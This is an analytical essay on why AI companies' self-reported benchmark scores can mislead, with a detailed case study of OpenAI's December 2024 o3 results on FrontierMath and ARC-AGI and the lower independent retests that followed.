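# Waiting for independent evaluation before trusting AI labs' benchmark scores

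## What a lab's benchmark score reports, and why Zvi Mowshowitz discounts it

AI companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a new model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or software bugs to repair, and people use it to compare models by a single number. Most of the published scores are self-reported, meaning that the company ran the tests itself. An independent evaluation is one that someone other than the developer has run or checked. Self-reported scores usually come out first. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that people use them to decide which company is ahead and which model to adopt.

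Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that covers AI news, with separate posts on major model releases. The release posts follow a fairly consistent format. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, his December 2025 post on an OpenAI model, has one section for the official benchmarks, another for other people's benchmarks, and then a long stretch of users' reactions, many of which he collected by asking for them in a post. Others share his suspicion. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading release documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors, though it grants that not everything in them is false.

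### The norm in his own words

In January 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a model that supposedly matched OpenAI's o1 and beat two other leading models by as much as 550% on some tests. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *AI #100* that he does not put "much trust in benchmarks except as an upper bound", and that he trusts them least from sources that have not proven reliable. He would wait for practical reports on the model, and he reserved his own testing time for two models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

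He had treated DeepSeek the same way a month before. When it released its v3 model in late December 2024, he noted that the company had no reputation for chasing benchmarks. He still withheld judgment, because nobody knows how good a model is until people have used it heavily, and almost nobody had yet. v3's official scores were level with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Within days, Mowshowitz concluded in *DeepSeek v3*, from private tests and users' accounts, that it was plausibly as good as GPT-4o but not as good as Sonnet. He called benchmarks "good negative selection", meaning that a model with bad scores is bad, but one with good scores isn't necessarily among the best.

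Mowshowitz had waited for users' reports as well as formal replication. One user ran about 10,000 short prompts that tested whether a model follows instructions, and v3 scored 51.7% against Sonnet's 64.9%. Another saw v3 complete a programming task in a single attempt after Sonnet failed it, but decided after more use that Sonnet was generally slightly smarter. Others complained that v3 repeated itself endlessly. Hardly any of these reports would pass as controlled experiments, but they cover things that a benchmark table leaves out, and sometimes those things are what separate two models. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores were nearly the same. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the small gaps in scores did not settle which model to use, and that people found the real differences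 by working with the models.

User reports have their own weakness because they may not arrive. In December 2025, Mowshowitz asked for experiences with DeepSeek v3.2 and got almost no responses. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, he counted the silence against the model, reasoning that people would have talked about an exciting one. He found the reaction to GPT-5.2 that month remarkably muted too, but he blamed fatigue with new models and concluded that he simply knew less than usual. Both readings are reasonable, but it is hard to tell in advance which applies.

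The phrase "upper bound" makes more sense as a guess that errors in published scores are more likely to raise them than lower them, not as a literal limit. Teams have more reason to look for bugs when a score is disappointing than when it is flattering, so mistakes that lower a score tend to be fixed before publication. A model can still be better than its scores. Chan points to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which did worse on benchmarks after training to follow instructions, although people preferred its answers.

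Mowshowitz also does not discount every lab's numbers equally. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he treated Anthropic's mid-2026 figures as enough to call Fable 5 the best model in the world and to estimate roughly by how much. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he wrote that the gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, was enough by itself to establish that the model could handle tasks that had been impossible before.

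### How an accurate score can mislead

Fraud is rare, and Chan judged that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, even when the headline is misleading. The problem is how a company gets a correct score.

The crudest case is contamination, in which the training text contains the test problems or close copies, so the model can recall answers that it could not have worked out. This can happen by accident, since people repost public benchmarks across the web. Sean Goedecke argues in a blog post on judging new models that it is naive to assume companies make no effort to do well on tests, if only by training on data similar enough to the test to produce strong results. Such training may teach the model something real. But the well-known SWE-bench coding problems are all in Python, and a model trained on similar material may still struggle in other languages.

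A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on it. The team runs the test on each candidate version and builds on the one that scores highest, so chance alone raises the result. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, describes trials of one OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Different prompts and settings gave average scores from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much. A team with ten equally good versions, each with a true score of about 77%, could therefore report something near 80% by publishing the best of the ten results.

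A score also depends on test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer, for example through longer reasoning or many attempts. More of it usually raises the score but makes answers slower or more expensive. Speciale, the high-compute variant of DeepSeek v3.2, did very well on an outsider's benchmark in December 2025, but it wrote an average of 47,000 tokens (fragments of words) per answer at 30 to 40 tokens a second, so each answer took about 20 to 26 minutes. That score doesn't measure the performance a customer would get if they needed a reply in ten seconds.

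The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model during a test, which supplies its tools, prompts and rules for retrying. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 of those coding problems, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone makes up to an 11% difference for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect can be far larger. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes scores from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, of 63%, or 99% with a harness adapted to the provider. Both are good measurements. The higher score is useful for judging what Astra can do with suitable support, and the lower one for comparing it with models that ran without such support.

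The number of attempts matters as much. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a model always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30, and has a one-in-ten chance per attempt on each of the remaining 40. With one attempt per problem, it solves 30 + 4 = 34 on average, a pass@1 score of 34%. Now suppose it gets eight attempts, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of solving each of those 40 problems rises to 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the same model solves about 23 of them and its pass@8 score is 53%. A customer who can easily check answers, say by running the code, can get much of that gain, while one who must act on the first answer gets the 34%. Counting many attempts can still be the right choice in a safety evaluation, where a single success may be a concern. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* endorses an earlier plan of Anthropic's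 to allow a model ten attempts in such an evaluation.

Companies also choose which results to show. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Chan pointed out that the other models in the comparison had no such prompt, and that GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. The same announcement covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old figures for GPT-4, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks they shared. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's charts "as always somewhat selected". He saw no reason for the chart at the top to show how much a rival model cost at its maximum setting.

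Some omissions change a score only slightly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on those 477 would correspond to between 67% and 71% on all 500, depending on the results for the other 23.

Finally, the model a lab tests may differ from the one it releases. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said his team could fairly easily tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to come "way at the top" of the Arena, a public leaderboard. The version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. Anthropic's Fable 5 raised a subtler problem in 2026, because its safeguards passed questions on biology or computer security to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz would count whichever model's answer comes back, since that is what the product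 can do as presented. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* objects that Anthropic can change such a score at any time by retuning the safeguards, but concedes that a score without them describes a version the public cannot use. Mowshowitz's rule seems right for a buyer, provided the score is dated.

### Degrees of independence

How much an outside test fixes these problems depends on what the outsider does. If the developer runs the test alone, readers have to trust the company's account of the settings and the number of attempts. An outsider who reviews the outputs and scoring from the developer's run can catch arithmetic errors and undisclosed retries, but will still confirm an inflated score if the problems were in the model's training data.

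An outsider who runs the test controls the setup. Epoch AI, for example, uses consistent, documented settings across models in its own evaluations. But if the developer has already seen the problems, contamination and tuning remain, because both happened before the outside evaluation began.

The remedy for those is a holdout set, a group of problems whose answers, and sometimes questions, the evaluator withholds from developers. In January 2025 Epoch described a plan for a weaker form of this for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI would receive the statements of 50 problems without the solutions, run its model on them and return the outputs for grading. That keeps the answers out of training but leaves the company in charge of scaffold and compute. In the stronger form, the outside evaluator also runs the model. Mowshowitz thought a substantial holdout was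 much better than full access, but he still saw an advantage for a company that can run most of a benchmark as often as it likes while its rivals have to ask Epoch to check.

Hobbyists' private benchmarks can serve as improvised holdouts, since a developer is unlikely to have tuned a model for a test it has never heard of. DeepSeek v3.2 did well on a few of these, and Mowshowitz concluded that its strength on benchmarks was probably real, especially in mathematics, but that it underperformed them in practice. Users' reports are useful even when a benchmark is well guarded, because they provide evidence of whether the test resembles what customers need, while a holdout only guards against models that have learned the test.

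Independent evaluators make mistakes too, and theirs often make a model's score too low. Many evaluators use a model through a third-party hosting service, and Epoch AI found services that cut answers short, returned empty ones or ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason. These problems were worse for newer models, and demand for results is highest in the first days after a release. The developer's own service would be a safer reference, but evaluators may hesitate to send it private questions. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one test between its own interface and the standard one. A low independent score in the first week is therefore weak evidence that a company inflated its figure, and on GPQA Diamond the developers' scores have matched independent runs.

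*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test models before release, using both the company's preferred tooling and a standard setup, and publish both scores at launch. This would remove much of the wait for independent results. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding so that no auditor depended on a single funder.

### The limit he sets to waiting

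Some sceptics discount benchmarks more than Mowshowitz thinks they should. In *AI #100* he quotes Samo Burja, who ignores benchmark records and looks at how people apply models to practical tasks, and Evan Zimmerman, who considers the revenue of AI companies and products the most important metric. Mowshowitz grants that revenue is the hardest metric to fake, but says it is a lagging indicator and that anyone who waits for it "will be deeply late to all the parties". Revenue also misses much of the value users get. DeepSeek was serving its model for free, and most users of ChatGPT and Claude paid either nothing or $20 a month and got more than that in value.

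Mowshowitz has more sympathy for Burja's test but finds it incomplete, because practical applications show only how far people have applied a model, which can fall well short of what it can do. He says nobody should write off a 13-year-old for having no revenue. The same objection applies to his own reliance on user reports, since people need time to learn what a new model is good for. He advises looking at a model's inputs and outputs and working out from the details what kind of thing it is. Anyone with access to the model can start doing this the day it comes out.

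## The o3 scores of December 2024 and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented a model called o3 in a half-hour livestream. Hardly anyone outside the company could try it. Willison (2024) reported in *Live blog* that safety researchers could apply for access, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to release a smaller version around the end of January and the full model shortly after. With no users' reports to wait for, people had to judge the model by its scores. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* calls the December one o3-preview.

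OpenAI's new model, o3, scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, and 25.2% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%. ARC Prize had tested the model on ARC-AGI-1, but OpenAI had measured the FrontierMath score itself, and nobody outside the company had checked it.

### The score that ARC Prize verified

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. GPT-4o scored 5%, and o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, scored 32% at its highest setting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3-preview solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished tasks with 6 separate attempts per task, and 87.5% with 1,024.

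The larger run used about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's token counts show roughly 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates twice. At the latest prices, the smaller run cost about $26 per task and the larger about $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. Only the smaller run's total cost was under the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

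OpenAI still had some influence over the test. It chose the two compute levels, and one of its researchers wrote the prompt, although the prompt did little more than ask for the common rule. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The test used different puzzles, so the training didn't reveal any answers, but it did give the model practice on the same kind of puzzle. ARC Prize disclosed the training in its report but had not yet tested a version without it, so it couldn't tell how much the practice had helped.

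ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but gave reasons for caution. A large ensemble of low-compute entries to its public competition could already reach 81% on a private set of tasks. Early tests also suggested that o3-preview might score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of compute.

### The score that only OpenAI had measured

OpenAI said much less about how it got the FrontierMath score. Epoch AI had launched the benchmark six weeks earlier with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. In OpenAI's chart, the bar for o3-preview had two shades of blue. The pale part reached 25.2%, the darker part stopped at about 7%, and the chart did not explain the difference. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, gave a hint during the livestream when he said that the model got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's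 *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

People interpreted the bars differently. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, described the 25.2% as pass@1, or one attempt per problem. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* interpreted the darker bar as a low-compute mode with 6 tries at each problem, and the pale one as a high-compute mode that used the best of 1,000. Those figures closely match the sample counts in ARC Prize's test, but OpenAI may not have used the same settings for mathematics. Other readers guessed that the darker bar showed single attempts and that the pale one showed results when the model attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer.

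The difference matters because if a problem counted as solved whenever any of 1,000 attempts was correct, someone would already need to know the answer to pick out the correct attempt. Voting doesn't require knowing the answer. It also fits both Besiroglu's description and Chen's, because it uses a lot of compute but submits only one answer for grading.

A vote could also explain the gap between the bars. Suppose a model can never solve 75 of 100 problems, and solves each of the other 25 on 28% of attempts. With single attempts it averages 7%. But FrontierMath answers tend to be large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so wrong answers seldom match one another. The right answer would win the vote on nearly all of those 25 problems, and the model would score about 25%.

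OpenAI did not say which FrontierMath problems o3 had solved. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of a difficult student competition, half require serious graduate-level knowledge, and the last quarter are close to research. The Fields medallists whose remarks made the benchmark famous, such as Terence Tao, had looked at research-level problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of o3's 25% score could have come from the easiest tier.

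Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, gave a partial answer, which Second Thoughts quotes. Of the problems he had seen models solve, about 40% were from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle one and 10% from the hardest. If the same split held for o3-preview, it solved about 40% of the easiest problems, 25% of the middle ones and 10% of the hardest. That would still be a large advance on 2%. But Glazer added that most of the solutions in the hardest tier, and many in the middle one, relied on heuristic shortcuts instead of real mathematical understanding.

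### How Mowshowitz read the scores

Mowshowitz largely accepted OpenAI's figures. His post on the announcement, *o3, Oh My*, has sections titled "GPQA Has Fallen" and "Codeforces Has Fallen", after a science benchmark and a competitive programming site, although both results came from OpenAI. He found it "rather crazy" that many people had recently thought a FrontierMath score like o3's was a year or more away. Besiroglu was one of them, with a median forecast of 25% by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz also quoted OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese's description of ARC-AGI and FrontierMath as strongly guaranteed to be uncontaminated, and didn't question it.

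Mowshowitz judged that ARC-AGI had only "kinda" fallen, since OpenAI had gone far over the compute limit for a full win. He thought much of the improvement over o1 came from spending more than $1,000 on a task, an increase OpenAI couldn't repeat many more times. He also shared an analysis by Mikel Bober-Irizar, who found that language models do much worse on ARC tasks as the grids get bigger, while people don't. Perhaps o3-preview did so well mostly because it could process a whole grid at once. Mowshowitz thought that would be a smaller general leap than the score suggested.

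Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, thought the training on public puzzles raised serious questions about the announcement. Mowshowitz disagreed. He answered that the puzzles were good data, that people also practise for tests, and that the previous record holder had trained on a much larger synthetic set. If anything, he thought, needing only about 300 puzzles and a very simple prompt counted in the model's favour.

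He has a good point, since a training set is meant for training. But his defence doesn't settle what he recognised as the real objection, that OpenAI had made its results look more impressive than they were. An OpenAI researcher said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had done no further tuning for particular domains. To find out how much the puzzles had helped, someone would have had to test a model that had never trained on them.

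So Mowshowitz did not apply his full discount here. He had good reason to accept the ARC-AGI score, because ARC Prize had verified it. But the FrontierMath score was self-reported, for a model the public couldn't use, and in January he treated Moonshot's figures for Kimi k1.5 as only an upper bound. OpenAI's longer record may partly explain the difference. FrontierMath's reputation probably mattered too, because most people thought Epoch AI kept the problems private and ran the tests itself. If that had been true, OpenAI would have had little opportunity to tune its model to the problems.

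### What came out in January

Epoch AI had given OpenAI most of the problems. On the day of the livestream, it added a footnote to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder. The footnote didn't mention funding or access to the problems.

In January 2025, a LessWrong user called meemi wrote that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and that many of the mathematicians working on it hadn't known. Mowshowitz reproduced the post in *AI #100*. Epoch AI had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them into online tools such as Overleaf, to prevent leaks. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers, and knew of no agreement preventing it from training on them.

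Besiroglu replied that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said it had verbally agreed not to train on them. He also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing that set. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* collects his comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had evaluated the model in-house and that Epoch AI had not verified the 25% score. He personally thought the score was "legit", but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

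Besiroglu then gave Mowshowitz a more exact account. Epoch AI had delivered about 200 of the 300 problems in early December. It had later agreed with OpenAI to select 50 of the other 100 as a holdout set, and had paused deliveries while they settled the arrangement. It had so far finished about 70 of those 100 problems but hadn't chosen the 50.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned all 300 problems, including the 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a set of even harder problems.

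Epoch AI's accounts differ on what the contract let it tell the mathematicians. In his LessWrong reply, Besiroglu said that the contract specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. In its later clarification, Epoch AI said that the agreement did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor but not name it, and Besiroglu did say that Epoch AI had told some contributors about funding from an unnamed lab. If so, the contract explains why contributors weren't told OpenAI's name, but not why many of them weren't told that there was a corporate sponsor. It is also unclear whether the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an unnamed sponsor would get the solutions.

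A mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath said in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* that, reading between the lines, it had been clear from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor and that OpenAI was an obvious candidate. The mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it.

### Whether the access mattered

Many critics worried less about training on the answers than about subtler uses of them. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on the LessWrong thread, could imagine OpenAI's researchers tuning a model by checking successive versions against the problems.

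*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* describes a more technical way to benefit from access to the problems. A reasoning model can be paired with a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of a solution and so helps steer the search toward more promising approaches. Before relying on such a grader for hard mathematics, a company needs to test it on hard problems with known solutions, and FrontierMath would be very good for that. The post doesn't claim that OpenAI did this, only that a promise not to train on the problems wouldn't rule it out.

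Mikhail Samin, another commenter, told Epoch AI to get the promise in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A written promise would have been just as hard to check, but breaking it would have carried more legal risk for OpenAI.

Others doubted that the access was worth much. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argued that OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for the same purpose, or hire mathematicians to write new ones with only a short delay. The commenter also suggested cost as a reason to let companies run the benchmark themselves, since OpenAI had spent roughly $400,000 on compute for the ARC-AGI test, enough to pay two or three researchers at Epoch AI.

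The dates also count in OpenAI's favour. It received the problems in early December and announced its score on the 20th. That left little time to steer the development of o3-preview, though enough to try different settings for the test. McAleese later denied that OpenAI had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The worry about tuning applies more to later models, because OpenAI would have the problems from the start of their development.

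Marcus first complained that OpenAI's competitors couldn't try the benchmark, then corrected himself, since Epoch AI could test their models. But only OpenAI could study the problems and solutions, which he called a large and unfair advantage. He also objected that OpenAI hadn't published which problems its model had solved or the reasoning it had used. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that Marcus demanded OpenAI disclose how far it had trained, "directly or indirectly", on the material. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not answered *Fortune*'s question about whether it had used its access in training.

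Mowshowitz summarized the argument in OpenAI's favour, which was that the company may have been able to target the test or even cheat, but wouldn't have, and would have gained little because everyone would soon find out how good the model was. Glazer likewise saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about an internal result. Mowshowitz also cited Daniel Litt, a mathematician who wrote one of the problems and did not feel misled, though that is evidence about how Epoch AI treated its contributors, not about the score. The prospect of exposure is a good reason to doubt outright fraud, but it protects less against tuning or an unusually generous compute setting, because a company can defend either of those even after outsiders get a lower score.

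Glazer said that the holdout test would be "airtight", with randomly chosen problems that OpenAI had never seen. Fifty problems would be enough to detect a model that had memorised answers. If o3-preview could solve only 7% of new problems, it would get about 3 or 4 right, compared with 12 or 13 at a 25% success rate. A smaller advantage would be harder to detect, because a model with a true success rate of 25% could score from about 13% to 37% on 50 problems by chance.

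Opinions of Epoch AI varied just as much. Romer wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Rute (2025), in a chat forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, granted that Epoch AI had made a huge mistake but thought people were being far too hard on it. He pointed out that until recently benchmarks had been public and anyone could train on them. FrontierMath was well guarded by comparison, but it favoured OpenAI, which had paid for it, while a public benchmark gives every company the same access.

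In *AI #100*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's verbal agreement a "pinky promise" and presumed that OpenAI still used the benchmark results to improve its models. But he did not think it had set out to rig the score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested that OpenAI might benefit from hidden complications in its results, because supporters could believe the results while sceptics dismissed them. Mowshowitz thought this was probably too clever. He supposed instead that OpenAI makes all its data suppliers keep their deals secret, that nobody there had noticed why this might be a problem for a benchmark, and that Epoch AI hadn't been willing to negotiate hard enough to prevent it.

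## What outside tests of o3 found in spring 2025

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model in the o3 family, on 31 January 2025, so outsiders could test it before the full o3. In the release post, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when set to high reasoning and prompted to use a Python tool. Without tools, it scored about 9%. OpenAI called the figures provisional.

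By March, Epoch AI had run o3-mini at the high setting itself and got 11%. The Python tool can't fully explain the difference, because Epoch AI provides one too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a test in which a model can reason and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point or none. o3-mini would have had a limit of about 100,000 tokens per problem for everything it read and wrote, since Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million, in November 2025.

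The two tests also differed in how much harder problems lowered the model's score. OpenAI reported over 28% on the hardest tier, nearly as high as its overall score. Epoch AI ran o3-mini at medium effort and found that it solved a much larger share of the easiest tier than of the other two. Whatever OpenAI did differently seems to have helped most on the hard problems.

### The released o3 on FrontierMath

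OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own result, which *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives as about 10%. OpenAI had announced 25.2% in December. Even o3-mini did slightly better than the released o3, and o4-mini, a small model released the same day, scored between 15% and 19%.

Chance does not explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. Epoch AI believes OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test had 290. On those numbers, o3-preview solved about 45 problems and the released o3 solved 29. If each problem is an independent draw from one large pool, the standard error of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.2 percentage points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch AI's. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors.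 The two sets probably share most of their problems, so the draws aren't independent, but that overlap should make chance differences smaller.

No single run on 180 problems could have produced the 25.2% score, because solving 45 gives 25.0% and solving 46 gives 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a different number of problems.

Epoch AI's 10% for o3 roughly matches the lower of OpenAI's December figures, the darker part of the o3 bar, which stopped at about 7%. On these sample sizes, the three-point difference is little more than one standard error. The o3-mini scores are also close, with 9% from OpenAI without tools and 11% from Epoch AI. In a comment on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer pointed out that each announcement had one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. The match may be partly luck, since Epoch AI's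 setup included a tool that OpenAI didn't use for its lower o3-mini score. Still, the darker part of the o3 bar was a fairly accurate guide to how the product would do.

OpenAI's later figures for the released model are also well below 25%. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 15.8% for o3 at high reasoning effort with Python. OpenAI's products did not reach the December level until summer 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, which could also use a browser and a terminal, scored 27.4% in July in a test that OpenAI ran and Epoch AI graded. GPT-5 scored 26.3% in August with Python alone.

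### The released o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize tested both o3-preview and the released o3 on the same semi-private set of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so any difference in their scores doesn't come from a change of tester or tasks. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. o3-preview had scored 76% and 88%.

The labels are easy to confuse because "low compute" in December meant six attempts at each task, while "low" in April was a setting for brief reasoning. The medium run returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have reached only 60%.

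At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, or about 30 tasks. That score looks close to the December ones, but ARC Prize kept it off the leaderboard. Answers that came back early were more often correct, and weaker settings tended to fail on the tasks that the high setting never answered. The 37 tasks were therefore probably easier than average, and someone who wanted a flattering number could have published the 82% without stating anything false. o3 would have scored 30% if it had failed all the unanswered tasks and 93% if it had solved them all.

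On ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March, o3 scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium. ARC Prize still called o3 at medium the strongest publicly available model it had tested. On ARC-AGI-1, typical models that reason in a single chain of thought levelled off at around 30%. The released o3 was much weaker than o3-preview on ARC Prize's puzzles, but it was a clear advance on earlier publicly available models.

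### What could explain the gaps

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 differs from o3-preview, and on the day of the release ARC Prize added a note about this to its December report. The released model could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses. OpenAI presumably used o3-preview for the FrontierMath score as well, although its statement was about the ARC-AGI test.

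It also said that it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, whereas o3-preview was trained on about 300 of the puzzles. The lack of this training may explain some of the drop, but too much else changed at the same time to tell how much.

Test-time compute also differed on ARC-AGI. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 did not offer the level available to o3-preview. For FrontierMath, the best evidence comes from Glazer, who had the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini. He described them as extremely long, and said that the model did a pretty good job of catching its own errors and backtracking until it found a solution it was confident in. He was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that level of performance from the model, but he didn't know what mix of compute, tools, scaffolding and voting produced the higher scores.

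A better scaffold is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores. OpenAI's own post on o3-mini reports that the model scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with an open-source scaffold and 61% with an internal one that OpenAI had built to get the most out of it. That 22-point difference is about as large as the gap between the two organizations' FrontierMath scores for o3-mini.

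The o3-mini gap may also help explain o3's. OpenAI published o3-mini's score on the day it released the model, whereas months of changes separated o3's score from its release. One FrontierMath contributor suspected that OpenAI had reported the score of its best internal version of o3-mini. But if the model was the same, compute and scaffolding were enough to triple its score, and they could account for most of o3's gap too, with or without a change of model.

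The change in problem set probably explains little. Epoch AI's later collection has 300 problems, 10 public and 290 private. If it includes all 180 of the earlier ones, and the released o3 had still solved the same 45 and failed every new problem, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The score would fall to 12% only if the 45 also included all ten public problems. The newer problems may have been harder, but it is unlikely that they were hard enough for o3 to fail every one.

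Some critics had worried that OpenAI's access to the problems and solutions had inflated the December score. The retest offers little support for that worry. By July OpenAI had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 problems in Epoch AI's test, and 10% would be a surprisingly low score for a model that had memorised the answers. However, the retest covered the released o3, and o3-preview could have been different. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see in FrontierMath's hardest set and 55% of those Epoch AI had held out. The difference was not statistically significant, but memorisation would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see.

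The December figures did not describe the product that OpenAI sold in April, but the retests don't show that the figures were false. On ARC-AGI, for example, ARC Prize had verified o3-preview's scores, and the released model still came in at least 23 points lower at the settings that ARC Prize could score. To check the 25.2% directly, Epoch AI would have needed o3-preview and the settings that OpenAI used.

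Crouse took the FrontierMath gap as a reminder to check version numbers, not necessarily as a reason to distrust benchmarks. Checking versions was sound advice in April, but it would not have helped in December, when OpenAI called the model simply o3 and there was no other version to compare. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* recommends caution about results from unreleased models, advice that readers could have followed in December.

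### Whether a correct score would have meant what people thought

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people misread the o3 scores even if the scores were correct. Its author won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, and had been "really freaked out" by the 25% score in December. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to win an olympiad gold medal easily.

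Then o3-mini came out with a FrontierMath score of 32%, but as far as the author knew, it could not solve a single recent olympiad problem. On a monthly Hungarian contest for high school students, it solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones, somewhat worse than the author had done in ninth grade. One problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while using each positive whole-number jump length exactly once. Five Hungarian students in eighth or ninth grade had solved it in December, but o3-mini kept getting even the final answer wrong.

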